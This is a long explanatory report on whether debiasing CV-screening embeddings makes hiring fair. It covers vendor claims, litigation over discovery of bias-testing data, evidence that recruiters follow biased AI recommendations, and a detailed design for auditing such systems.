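None of these regimes requires a test of whether embeddings still leak gender or race. That is reasonable for the law, because leakage harms applicants only if it changes decisions. But it means nobody outside the vendor has to check its claim to have removed this information.

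### Why there is so little public evidence

Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone how others scored. Wiessner's Reuters report, carried by Claims Journal, gives this as one likely reason for the lack of lawsuits, along with the difficulty of suing over new technology.

Even people who sue may not get a company's bias-testing data. In May 2026 Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's data, because the company's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but she held that this did not waive the privilege. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* advises companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results can stay confidential.

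The ruling may encourage some companies to test their tools when they would otherwise have feared creating evidence against themselves. It also lets a vendor tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results. For a buyer, such a statement is evidence only that a test took place.

The plaintiffs also asked for the applications that Workday's customers had received. Workday stores this data, but its contracts give ownership to the customers, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. Beeler ruled that Workday did not legally control the data. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday, and Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this themselves. She did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it hires with the same tools.

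Some of the gaps have simpler causes. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages, so an age disparity is hard to measure directly. The plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to pursue evidence, and in January 2026 Lin said there were signs they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

The lack of findings against deployed tools and the number of complaints are therefore both weak evidence of whether the tools discriminate. Employers are better placed than courts or researchers to find out, because they hold the applications, scores and decisions for their own vacancies.

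## Why might users assume that debiasing has solved the problem?

Users may assume that debiasing has solved the problem because each step towards that conclusion sounds reasonable. A method lowers a bias score, the vendor calls its product debiased, and the employer concludes that its hiring decisions will be fair. Vendors have often published little evidence for such claims, and when several companies supply parts of a system, it's possible that none of them has tested the whole. Human review is a weak safeguard because people tend to follow biased recommendations. In a 2025 experiment, participants favoured the same racial group as the AI up to 90% of the time. No study appears to have tested whether the word "debiased" itself makes people trust a tool too much.

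### From a lower score to a fair decision

Suppose a vendor's probe identified applicants' gender correctly 95% of the time before debiasing and 55% of the time afterwards, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The vendor advertises the product as debiased, and an employer buys it expecting it to treat men and women equally.

The embedding might still reveal gender even though the probe failed to detect it, because a different probe, or the same probe within a single occupation, might succeed. Gonen and Goldberg warned in 2019 that a CV classifier could still use the associations left in debiased word embeddings. Even if the embedding did hide gender, gender could still affect the results through other parts of the product. A language model that re-ranks the shortlist may read the original CVs, and a scoring model trained on past decisions may have learned to penalise career breaks.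 A product that treated men and women equally in the vendor's tests also might not do so for this employer's vacancy, applicants and cutoff. Scores calculated from embeddings are only weakly related to the fairness of decisions.

The argument is persuasive partly because it uses "bias" in two senses, first to mean information in an embedding and then to mean unfair treatment of applicants. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues observe in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) that precise definitions of fairness should have made companies' claims more specific, but have sometimes lent "undue credence to vague claims".

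Tests of decisions can also mislead if the test data contain label bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes research by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination in hiring, in which some classifiers looked unbiased on the usual measures. After the researchers corrected the labels in the test data, a disparity of 10 percentage points remained.

### What vendors claim

In April 2019 Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold automated assessments of job applicants, mostly questionnaires, video interviews and games. Fifteen companies mentioned bias, and PredictiveHire wrote that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Only seven discussed legal compliance or unequal selection rates for their own products, and three of those named the four-fifths rule.

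HireVue and pymetrics gave more detail. They tested their models for unequal selection rates and, if they found a problem, removed features closely correlated with a protected attribute or gave them less weight. Testing selection rates provides better evidence than a leakage score because it measures outcomes, but the results apply only to people like those in the test data. Raghavan and colleagues point out that results could differ between recent graduates applying for sales jobs in Michigan and people who left school early applying for warehouse jobs in New York. Equal selection rates also don't show that an assessment is equally good at identifying the best people in each group. The researchers read only public material, so some vendors may have done more testing than they disclosed.

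Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, studied the marketing of three companies known for video-interview tools. One of them, Retorio, advertised "debiased models" that were "blind to age, gender, or skin color". The company said it compared groups' average personality scores and would correct any significant differences, and concluded that it evaluated applicants "regardless of their skin color, gender, or age". That conclusion doesn't follow, because groups with equal average scores can still be selected at different rates. Of ten other video tools they checked, five were marketed as reducing bias, with no evidence provided. Censia, whose software can hide candidates' names and other identifying details, was more careful and admitted that this feature "isn't a silver bullet".

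Drage and Mackereth mainly object that a company cannot strip gender and race out of a person's record, because both affect the person's whole working life and how employers judge it. This fits the statistical evidence that information about gender overlaps with information about occupation and experience. They also worry that an employer will treat diversity as something it has bought and neglect problems in its own workplace. They did not test the tools, and they accept that such products may help some employers recruit a more diverse workforce.

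There is less evidence about current vendors. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) still relies on reviews published in 2020 for evidence of the gap between what vendors claim and what they can substantiate, which suggests that nobody has repeated those reviews for companies selling CV embeddings. Vendors still make such claims. Workday said in 2026 that its technology looks only at job qualifications, and *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that Aon marketed hiring tests as "bias-free" even though they discriminated by race or disability.

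### When several companies supply the system

An employer may buy screening software from a vendor that uses another company's embedding model. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue that every company in such a chain can meet its own obligations while the whole system discriminates. They base this on a review of research and regulations, without new measurements. The earlier example of groups A and B, with an impact ratio of 0.38 after debiasing, shows how it could happen.

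| Organisation | What it could truthfully report | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the embedding | The groups have equal averages, and a linear probe does no better than guessing | Which jobs and cutoffs customers will use |
| Screening vendor | Half of each group scores above the median | How strict the employer's cutoff is |
| Employer | It applies the same cutoff to everyone | That one group's scores are more spread out |

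Small disparities can also build up across stages run by different companies. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and one company's filter passes 100 men and 80 women, an impact ratio of 0.80. Another company's ranking then selects 50 men and 32 women from them, again a ratio of 0.80. Each company can report that it meets the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is 32/50, or 0.64.

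Sharma and Molamohammadi use a fictional employer to illustrate the problem of assigning blame. Eighteen months into the contract, the employer's software vendor takes over the company that built the matching model, and the version in use no longer matches the one in the fairness documents. A recruiter notices that the system is filtering out some groups at a higher rate than others. The vendor blames the employer's cutoff, the employer blames the model, and neither can see the design choices made before the takeover. Even if they found the cause, the employer could not change the model and the vendor could not change the employer's settings.

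Changing the model is a particular risk with debiased embeddings, because a debiasing map fitted to one embedding model will not work on its replacement. The numbers in the two models' embeddings measure different things, so the vendor has to fit and test the map again. The employer may not know that the model has changed.

Sharma and Molamohammadi believe that no single organisation can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. This seems too pessimistic about detecting bias. An employer can compare who applied with who passed without looking inside the model, if it has the applications and reliable information about applicants' groups. Finding and fixing the cause are harder because both may require the vendor's help.

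### Tools that look neutral because they judge badly

Even an employer that tests the complete system can judge it fair when it merely fails to identify qualified applicants. In the earlier example, 80 of the 200 men and 40 of the 100 women are qualified. Software that passes 30% of applicants at random will on average pass 60 men and 30 women, including 24 of the qualified men and 12 of the qualified women. These numbers give an impact ratio of 1.00 and a qualified-applicant gap of zero, but only 40% of the people who pass are qualified, the same proportion as among all applicants.

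Kevin Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* uses the term "illusion of neutrality" for a model that appears unbiased only because it can't meaningfully judge candidates. Webster tested 13 versions of eight free chatbots with CVs written for three different jobs. The fast version of Grok appeared unbiased on two of the three CVs, giving each the same average score whatever name was on it. Webster then removed the names and asked the chatbots to also score each CV for the other two jobs. For a job as an HR manager, Grok gave the HR candidate 92 out of 100, a fraud-prevention candidate 92 and a finance manager 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same three candidates 83, 61 and 24.

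Webster also wrote two CVs for service workers with no finance experience and had the chatbots score them for a finance director job. Grok gave 15 to the ordinary CV and 92 to the one full of absurd uses of financial terms, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital.

This is a small study by one person, using a few invented CVs and consumer chatbots from 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current models or embedding rankers. Grok's score of 15 also shows that it could recognise at least one unsuitable candidate. But heavy debiasing could create the same illusion in an embedding by removing information about skills as well as gender. Parasurama and Sedoc removed both when they deleted 40,000 features from real CVs.

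### Do recruiters correct biased recommendations?

Many employers rely on recruiters to catch the software's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. It also reports an experiment testing whether such review counteracts racial bias.

The researchers recruited people online in the United States and analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 of them. Of the 16 jobs, eight had high status and pay (such as nurse practitioner) and eight had low status and pay (such as housekeeper). In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone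 who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants saw no recommendations in the first round and simulated AI recommendations in the next three. The researchers based the "moderate" level of bias on new rankings by the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested, and also used a reversed version that favoured the other group. With "severe" bias, the AI recommended only white candidates or only non-white candidates. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often participants chose more white candidates.

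| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. The 75% in the table means they selected about 88% of the white candidates and 63% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.71. Without AI recommendations, the ratio was about 0.99.

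Distrusting the AI did not reliably stop it from influencing people. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes about race and status changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias against those stereotypes changed them by 49 points. Hiring experience made no significant difference in an exploratory analysis.

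The researchers also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link ideas, in this case race and social status. Taking the test first made people about 13 percentage points more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. The order of the tasks had a significant effect on how choices differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The test seems to have made choices less stereotyped in general, but the study does not establish that it made people follow the AI less closely.

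Recruiters would probably follow a recommendation to choose a clearly worse candidate less often than the experiment suggests, because its four main candidates were so similar that participants could agree with the AI without choosing a worse one. The experiment also used only male candidates, and the participants were not making real hiring decisions. Still, recruiters often choose between similar CVs, and a small bias in the software can then decide who is selected.

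Human review is therefore not an independent check if reviewers see the software's recommendations before forming their own view. Reviewers who see only the shortlist can't reconsider anyone below the cutoff. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop does not solve this problem. Webster cites another experiment in which about 60% of participants failed to notice that a hiring algorithm was biased, even when prompted to look for bias. Wilson and colleagues would still keep people involved, because they can adapt to circumstances and take responsibility for decisions. Their participants chose evenly without AI, so reviewers might be more useful if they judged some CVs before seeing the scores, but the study did not test this.

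### Has anyone measured the effect of the label?

The label "debiased" could plausibly lead people to trust a hiring tool too much, but this is unproven. No published experiment appears to have compared how much people trust the same tool with and without the label.

The closest evidence concerns trust in AI generally. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that people who tended to trust AI were as good as others at noticing direct bias, but less likely to consider the model unfair when the bias worked through proxies. The bias that remains in debiased embeddings usually works through proxies. *Gender equity in hiring* describes research in which people were less likely to see bias in unequal results for men and women when an algorithm had made the decisions.

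People's trust in software depends on how it behaves. In *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021), gender bias in a financial advice app reduced trust even among the users it favoured. But a recruiter who sees one CV at a time may never notice the kind of disparity that would reduce their trust.

### Is imperfect debiasing still an improvement?

A vendor could reply that employers have to screen applicants somehow, and that imperfect debiasing may be better than no debiasing or recruiters working alone. There is evidence for this. Adversarial training helped a RoBERTa model identify many more of the best female candidates in a set of synthetic CVs, and field experiments show that human recruiters discriminate. Raghavan and colleagues add that American courts might treat cheap and effective debiasing as a less discriminatory alternative, so an employer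 could be liable for refusing to use it.

Webster also summarises a more favourable study of a commercial hiring platform by Kassir and colleagues. It covered about 400,000 candidates assessed by 60 models, which the platform had built for 26 employers and trained partly for fairness. The combined impact ratios were 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers are affiliated with the platform, and combined figures can hide poor results from individual models. Training a model for fairness is also different from debiasing an embedding.

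Because recruiters tend to follow the software's recommendations, making those recommendations less biased would probably make recruiters' choices less biased too, which makes effective debiasing more valuable. But participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment chose about as evenly without AI as with balanced recommendations, so an employer can't assume that its own recruiters are more biased than a debiased tool.

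The vendor's reply holds if, given the same applicants and number of places, the debiased system selects more of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group than the realistic alternative would, without choosing noticeably worse candidates overall. It fails if debiasing hardly changes the decisions, as happens when linear methods are applied to real biographies.

Debiasing can also lead to less fair hiring decisions if the employer becomes less careful. Suppose a tool has a qualified-applicant gap of 15 percentage points, and recruiters reduce the gap in the employer's decisions to 8 points by checking rejected CVs. Debiasing reduces the tool's gap to 10 points, and the employer, believing the problem solved, stops the checks. The gap in the employer's decisions then grows from 8 points to 10, even though the tool is fairer.

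## What should an audit of a debiased CV screening system include?

An audit should test the system on one kind of job, using the employer's actual applicants and cutoff. Besides probing the embedding for information about gender or race, the auditor has to find out who passes, whether the system identifies qualified people, and whether debiasing works better than simpler alternatives. Published standards call for only a few of these tests, mainly comparisons of selection rates. The others are based on evidence about how debiased systems fail.

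### Defining the use

The auditor should first describe what the system does for this employer, which might be ranking about 800 applicants for nursing posts at three hospitals, with recruiters reading the top 50. The auditor should also record the versions of the embedding model, debiasing map and scoring model, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. Gao and colleagues found that the direction of racial and gender gaps varied between language models, so the auditor should look for gaps in both directions and repeat the tests after every update.

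An audit should cover at least the groups protected by law where the applicants live. An employer that copies the list in New York City's audit rules will miss age and disability. The auditor should also choose in advance which combinations of groups to examine, such as older women or Black men.

Limits for acceptable results should come before the results too. Yashwant and colleagues warn against "threshold-shopping", in which an auditor adjusts the limits until the system passes. Testing many groups creates a similar problem, because some will differ by chance. *Fairness Is Not Enough* handled this by treating a difference as confirmed only if its p-value was below 0.0028, instead of the usual 0.05, and calling weaker results exploratory. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if only chance were at work.)

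### Probing the embedding

Probes require CVs from people whose attributes the auditor knows. The auditor should divide these people into three separate sets, one to fit the debiasing map, one to train the probes and one to measure what the probes can predict. All of a person's CVs should go in the same set, because a probe might otherwise identify the person.

The auditor should run linear and nonlinear probes on both the original and debiased embeddings. A probe that can't detect gender in the original is too weak to show that debiasing removed it. The auditor can also shuffle the gender labels and retrain the probes. If a probe still does better than chance on new CVs, something is wrong with the test.

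The auditor should then measure leakage among people with the same occupation and similar qualifications, because making the groups' averages equal overall can leave or create differences within an occupation. Few employers will have enough CVs to train a good probe for each occupation, but they can train one probe on everyone, using each person's occupation and embedding as inputs, and measure its accuracy within each occupation.

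These tests can detect a debiasing method that failed or that doesn't suit the employer's applicants. They miss leakage that can be detected only with a different probe or more data, and they don't show whether the leakage changes any decisions. They also require the embeddings. If the vendor refuses access, the auditor can still run every test that needs only CVs and scores.

### Changing one detail at a time

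A counterfactual test shows whether the system responds to a particular sign of a protected attribute. Changing affiliations and career breaks is more informative if the vendor already deletes names and pronouns. To test a career break, the auditor can compare three CVs with the same total years of experience: one with a two-year break for childcare, one with a two-year break for travel and one with no break. This separates a penalty for parents from a penalty for any break.

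Each test also needs a control edit that should make no difference, such as another name from the same group or different line breaks.

In their audit design for embedding rankers, Yashwant and colleagues start with CVs that contain no personal details, some of which match the job and some of which clearly don't, and add the same personal details to both. Including both kinds is useful because a test with only qualified applicants would miss a system that wrongly promotes unqualified people from a favoured group.

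An auditor should alter one CV at a time and leave the rest of the pool unchanged. Yashwant and colleagues instead rank each set of altered CVs separately, so a CV that mentions a disability competes only with others altered in the same way. Suppose a ranker takes 0.015 off the similarity score of every such CV. Their order would stay the same, so the measures based on rank would not reveal the penalty, and the average change would be within the researchers' limit of 0.02. In a real applicant pool, the same penalty would put a disabled person behind everyone who had scored less than 0.015 below them.

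The nine altered versions in their example also change several details at once. One describes an older disabled woman, so auditors could not tell whether a lower score was due to her age, sex or disability. Auditors should change each detail separately before they test combinations.

The choice of denominator also matters, because a small share of all candidates can be a much larger share of the shortlist. In the example, at most 3.2% of candidates crossed the cutoff in either direction after an edit. Each shortlist had 10 places for 100 candidates, and everyone who dropped out was replaced, so an average of 1.6 of the 10 shortlisted candidates, or 16%, lost their places.

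Finally, the audit should check that the edited CVs are still equally good. A language model that adds a woman's name might also tone down her achievements. Yashwant and colleagues check for this by comparing similarity scores before and after the edit, but they are testing those same scores for bias, so the check can't distinguish a biased ranker from a badly edited CV. People should therefore read a sample. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, read 80 pairs of generated CVs and removed four with minor errors.

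### Separating names from qualifications

A gap between men's and women's average scores could come from their names, differences in their experience, or both. American law treats these causes differently, since an employer may be able to justify a gap that comes from job-related qualifications. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) presents 60,884 synthetic CVs created to separate the causes.

The researchers began with survey records of the sex, race, age, state and education of American nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers aged 18 to 44. They estimated years of experience from another survey and drew names according to how common they are among people of that sex, age or race. Men and women in the data therefore differ in their qualifications roughly as they do in the population, which is not true of CVs that differ only in their names.

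The method compares combinations of characteristics. Let S(a, b) be the average score of CVs with group a's education and experience and group b's names and addresses, where m stands for men and w for women. The effects are

through education and experience: ½[S(m, m) − S(w, m) + S(m, w) − S(w, w)]

through names and addresses: ½[S(m, m) − S(m, w) + S(w, m) − S(w, w)]

Suppose a model gives 3 points for each year of experience if the CV has a man's name and 2 points if it has a woman's. Men average 10 years and women 8. Then S(m, m) is 30, S(w, w) is 16, S(m, w) is 20 and S(w, m) is 24. Experience accounts for ½(6 + 4) = 5 points of the 14-point gap, and names for ½(10 + 8) = 9. Each formula averages two differences because the value of extra experience depends on whether the CV has a man's or a woman's name.

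Yu and colleagues also estimate a "direct" effect, the part of the gap that passes through neither path. They used language models to score the CVs from 0 to 100. In these results for text CVs, positive numbers favour men.

| Model and occupation | Total gap | Education and experience | Name and address | Direct | Name, address and direct combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, accountants | 2.34 | 2.02 | −3.05 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
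| GPT-4o-mini, accountants | 1.18 | 1.59 | −2.63 | 2.22 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | 1.08 | 2.03 | −6.21 | 5.25 | −0.96 |
| Mistral 7B, construction labourers | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2.43 | −2.43 | 0.00 |

The researchers found a significant direct effect in 49 of 80 tests on CVs without photographs. They conclude that the models inferred gender or race from other details and used that inference. They interpret the Mistral result as discrimination that an ordinary comparison would miss, because opposite effects cancel out and leave no significant total gap.

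Imprecise estimation is a simpler explanation for at least some of this. A model that reads only text can infer someone's gender only from the CV, and the researchers generated the CVs from details they had recorded. If they had measured both paths exactly, the direct effect should have been close to zero. But the analysis sorts first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and reduces seven levels of education to three, so differences within those categories can be counted as part of the direct effect. Few men have female-typical names, so it is also hard to separate the effect of a name from the effect of being a man. An error in one estimate would then produce an opposite error in the other, and the two Mistral figures do cancel almost exactly.

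The combined column is therefore safer to rely on. It suggests that education and experience explain most of the gap for Llama, and that Gemini would slightly favour women if men and women had the same qualifications. Comparing only average scores would not have shown this.

An employer that can rescore CVs can measure the effect of names more directly by shuffling the names among its real applicants, scoring the CVs again and repeating this many times. If the gap between men and women falls from 5 points to 3, names accounted for about 2 points. The same method works with addresses and with cosine similarity scores. Shuffling and the indirect estimate both miss proxies that the auditor doesn't separate out. The schools in *PopResume* are fictional and its CVs have no section for clubs or volunteering, so auditors can't use the dataset to test any of these as proxies.

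Someone also has to decide which details count as qualifications, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their division is only one possible choice. If a job doesn't need a degree, a gap that comes from degrees isn't legitimate just because it appears under "education".

### Testing decisions at the employer's cutoff

The auditor should next run a complete set of past applications through the system and apply the employer's cutoff. The basic results are selection rates and impact ratios for each type of job, for groups defined by one attribute and for groups defined by several, such as Black women.

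Yashwant and colleagues use "impact ratio" for a different calculation. They divide the share of CVs that keep their shortlist places after an edit by the share that keep them without one, which is always 100%. The result measures stability, so an employer shouldn't report it as evidence that a system meets the four-fifths threshold for selection rates.

Rank also matters if recruiters start at the top of the list and stop when they have enough candidates. Reporting each group's share of the top 10, 25 and 50 would reveal whether a system shortlists women but places most of them near the bottom, and would also show what would happen if the employer changed the cutoff.

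None of this shows whether the right people passed. To measure the qualified-applicant gap, the auditor needs assessors to judge applicants on both sides of the cutoff without seeing the scores, the past decisions or, as far as possible, the applicants' groups. If assessing every rejected CV is impractical, a random sample is enough.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants pass. Assessors read all 100 CVs and one in five of the other 900. Among those who passed, they find 36 qualified men and 24 qualified women. In the sample of rejected applicants, they find 12 qualified men and 12 qualified women, which suggests about 60 of each among all 900.

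| | Qualified and passed | Qualified and rejected (estimate) | Share of qualified applicants who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36 | 12 × 5 = 60 | 36/96 = 38% |
| Women | 24 | 12 × 5 = 60 | 24/84 = 29% |

The gap is about 9 percentage points. This test detects the failure that matters most to applicants, but it is only as reliable as the assessors.

### Can the system recognise a better candidate?

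A system that assesses everyone poorly can look fair, so the auditor should also use pairs of CVs in which one candidate is clearly better. Castleman and colleagues created such pairs from 186 job descriptions. They generated a CV with exactly the required qualifications, then made a second version by removing one to three of them or adding one to three that the employer preferred. Everything else stayed the same, so they knew which candidate was better without relying on a recruiter's opinion.

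They asked nine language models to choose between the candidates or decline. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, picking the better candidate in 96% of pairs overall. When the candidates differed in only one qualification, its success rate was 87% or 93%, depending on which model had written the CVs, and GPT-4o-mini's was 50% or 59%. Most models' errors were refusals to choose, but Llama 3.1 8B chose the worse candidate in about two-thirds of its errors. On real CVs from an online forum, altered in the same way, average success was 9 percentage points lower. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

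An embedding ranker has no option to abstain, so the auditor should count how often the better CV scores higher and how often it passes the cutoff when the worse one doesn't. Castleman and colleagues also reworded CVs without changing the qualifications, which provides a useful baseline for judging score changes. If rewording typically moves a CV's similarity score by 0.010 and removing a required qualification lowers it by only 0.005, the ranker can't reliably detect that qualification.

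The auditor should run the same pairs of CVs before and after debiasing. If the share of pairs in which the system ranks the better CV higher falls from 92% to 80%, debiasing has removed information about skills. The auditor should also give the better CV a woman's name and the worse one a man's, then swap the names, to see whether the errors affect women and men equally.

An audit should test the output that the employer uses. In *Can AI Judge You?*, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version when asked for a yes-or-no decision. The score cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across four models, so an employer should recheck its cutoff when it changes models.

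Clear pairs can expose a system that can't judge basic fit for the job, but not one that fails only on subtler choices. Castleman and colleagues describe success on them as necessary but not sufficient. Even "clear" differences can be debatable. In *Can AI Judge You?*, 15 experts reviewed CVs constructed in much the same way, and their average agreement with the intended results was 81%.

### Comparing the alternatives

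To show an employer what debiasing would add, the auditor should put the same applicants through four versions of the system: the original, one with scrubbed text, one with debiasing, and one with both. The number of places should stay constant. If the product includes a trained scoring model, the vendor should retrain it for each version, since retraining can undo part of the improvement.

Another useful comparison is with embeddings from which the developer has removed a random direction. If removing random directions often produces as large an improvement as debiasing, the auditor has little evidence that debiasing caused the improvement.

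The comparison with current practice should use recruiters who work under normal time pressure and can't see the software's scores. They should choose from the whole applicant pool or a random sample of it, not from a shortlist that the software produced. Different people should decide which applicants are qualified. Otherwise, the recruiters' choices will look accurate because they set the standard themselves.

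This stage detects debiasing that makes no difference or works less well than deleting a few words, but it can't show whether an untested option would have worked better.

### Testing the steps before and after the embedding

Parsing errors can disadvantage applicants before the software computes an embedding. A parser may scramble the text of a two-column CV, fail to recognise a foreign degree or treat part-time work as a gap. The auditor should compare the extracted text with the original for a sample of CVs from each group, correct the errors and rescore the corrected CVs. The number that then cross the cutoff shows how much the errors affected screening results.

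Extraction can also make an embedding look fairer than it is. Yashwant and colleagues tested CVs that a language model had rewritten under fixed headings. None of the headings covered names or ages, so the score changes they found may have been small only because the rewriting left out personal details. If the vendor later embeds the full text, the result may not hold. The auditor should test the embedding on both the full text and the rewritten version.

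If a language model scores or compares CVs, the auditor should repeat each request and reverse the order of the candidates. All four models in *Can AI Judge You?* chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Sharma and Molamohammadi list other tools that may affect the same applicants, including software that writes job descriptions, finds candidates or analyses interviews. The audit should at least record which of these tools the employer uses.

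To test human review, the auditor can randomly assign recruiters to see the scores or not, then have them choose from the same CVs, including some below the cutoff. Recruiters who correct the software's mistakes should select more of the qualified people it underrated. Recruiters may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the auditor should also examine their ordinary decisions. Neither *Can AI Judge You?* nor Castleman and colleagues' study covers recruiters' behaviour, so a good result on their tests would not show whether recruiters correct the software's mistakes.

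### Obtaining data on protected attributes

An auditor needs applicants' real attributes for probes and selection rates, but not for counterfactual tests. The best source is usually a voluntary question after the application, with an explanation of why the employer is asking. The employer should store the answers separately from the CVs, keep them from recruiters and the scoring model, and let only the auditor link them. The auditor should compare the selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't, because a low response rate can distort the results.

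If too few applicants answer, the auditor can pay volunteers to provide their CVs and describe themselves. Volunteers may differ from the real applicants, but their self-descriptions will be better labels than guesses based on names.

The law affects what data employers may collect. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets suppliers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. British law allows some processing of sensitive data to monitor equality of opportunity. In both the EU and Britain, employers should settle the legal basis, the storage period and who has access before collecting the data.

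American employers may soon face fewer requirements to collect such data. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC voted in July to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and job category. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* says the proposal would also end related record-keeping duties. These reports cover employees rather than applicants, and ending them would not prohibit employers from conducting an audit.

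Disability data may be harder to obtain. According to DLA Piper's *US federal*, federal contractors had to stop using the government's disability self-identification form by 21 September 2026. It also advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact. A contractor that wants to audit for disability bias should either get legal advice before replacing the form with its own questions, or use volunteers and synthetic CVs.

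### Who should run the audit, and what should they publish?

The vendor has the embeddings and the employer has the applications and decisions, but neither benefits from finding a problem, so an outside auditor should choose the tests, draw the samples and hold the data on protected attributes. The auditor should not have helped to build or sell the system, and its fee should not depend on the result. The contract should give it enough access to run the scoring itself instead of relying on the vendor's figures. The contract should also state who will receive the results, because the companies may otherwise use legal privilege to keep them confidential.

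The audit record should allow someone else to repeat the work. It should contain:

- the definition of the use, the limits and any later changes to them
- the versions and settings of every component, including prompts and cutoffs
- the source and size of each sample, and how many people's attributes are unknown
- the edited CVs, the instructions to assessors and how often the assessors disagreed
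- every result, including failed tests and tests that the auditor could not run

The published version should leave out personal data, and combine or withhold results for groups so small that readers could identify someone. It should still include the job, the cutoff, the audit date, the number of people in each group and the main results with their margins of error.

A single overall score is a poor substitute for separate results because it can hide repeated failures for one group. Yashwant and colleagues combine 90 results into a risk score by counting each failure as 3 points and each borderline result as 1, then dividing the total by the maximum of 270. A system could fail all nine measures for one of the altered versions, such as the one that describes an older disabled woman, and pass everything else. Its score would be 27/270 = 0.10, which they label "low risk".

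They also propose giving executives a second, more lenient set of limits, for example allowing an average score change of 0.04 instead of 0.02. Their reports would show and label both sets, but the people deciding whether to use the system would be the most likely to look only at the lenient one. Publishing one set with a plain explanation would be better.

### Published standards and the full set of tests

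New York City's rules are the clearest published standard for part of this audit. The EU's AI Act sets broader duties but does not prescribe particular tests.

The American guidelines of 1978 cover selection rates and how employers can show that a selection method is job-related, but they may not last. National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action on rescinding the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. Federal personnel regulations dropped their references to the guidelines on 31 July, but NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that agencies must still use job-related selection procedures and that the change has limited practical effect on private employers.

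In the table, "evidence" means that the test follows from research on how these systems fail, not from a published standard.

| Test | Failure it catches | What it can miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the use | Tests on the wrong job, applicants or cutoff | Groups that nobody thought to include | Evidence; the EU requires documentation |
| Linear and nonlinear probes, overall and within occupations | Failed debiasing and leakage among similar applicants | Leakage that needs another probe; effects on decisions | Evidence |
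| Counterfactual edits with irrelevant edits as a control | Responses to names, affiliations or career gaps | Bias that doesn't depend on the edited details | Evidence |
| Causal test of names and qualifications | Opposite effects that cancel out; gaps due to names | Proxies that the auditor did not separate out | Evidence |
| Selection rates and impact ratios, including combined groups | Unequal chances of passing | Whether the right people pass | New York's rules and the 1978 guidelines; testing at the employer's own cutoff and by job follows from evidence |
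| Qualified-applicant gap and position in the ranking | Qualified people rejected or ranked too low | Bias shared by the assessors | Evidence |
| Pairs with a known better candidate | Inability to recognise relevant qualifications | Mistakes on subtler choices | The 1978 guidelines cover job-relatedness; this test follows from evidence |
| Comparison with the original, scrubbed text and recruiters | Debiasing that adds nothing or does harm | Better options that nobody tried | Evidence |
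| Text extraction and human review | Bias from outside the embedding; recruiters who only follow the ranking | Changes in recruiters' behaviour after the audit | The EU requires human oversight; these tests follow from evidence |
| Independent auditor and published results | Selective testing and reporting | Problems in data that the companies withhold | New York's rules; the fuller record follows from evidence |

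## How should the results of such an audit be read and acted on?

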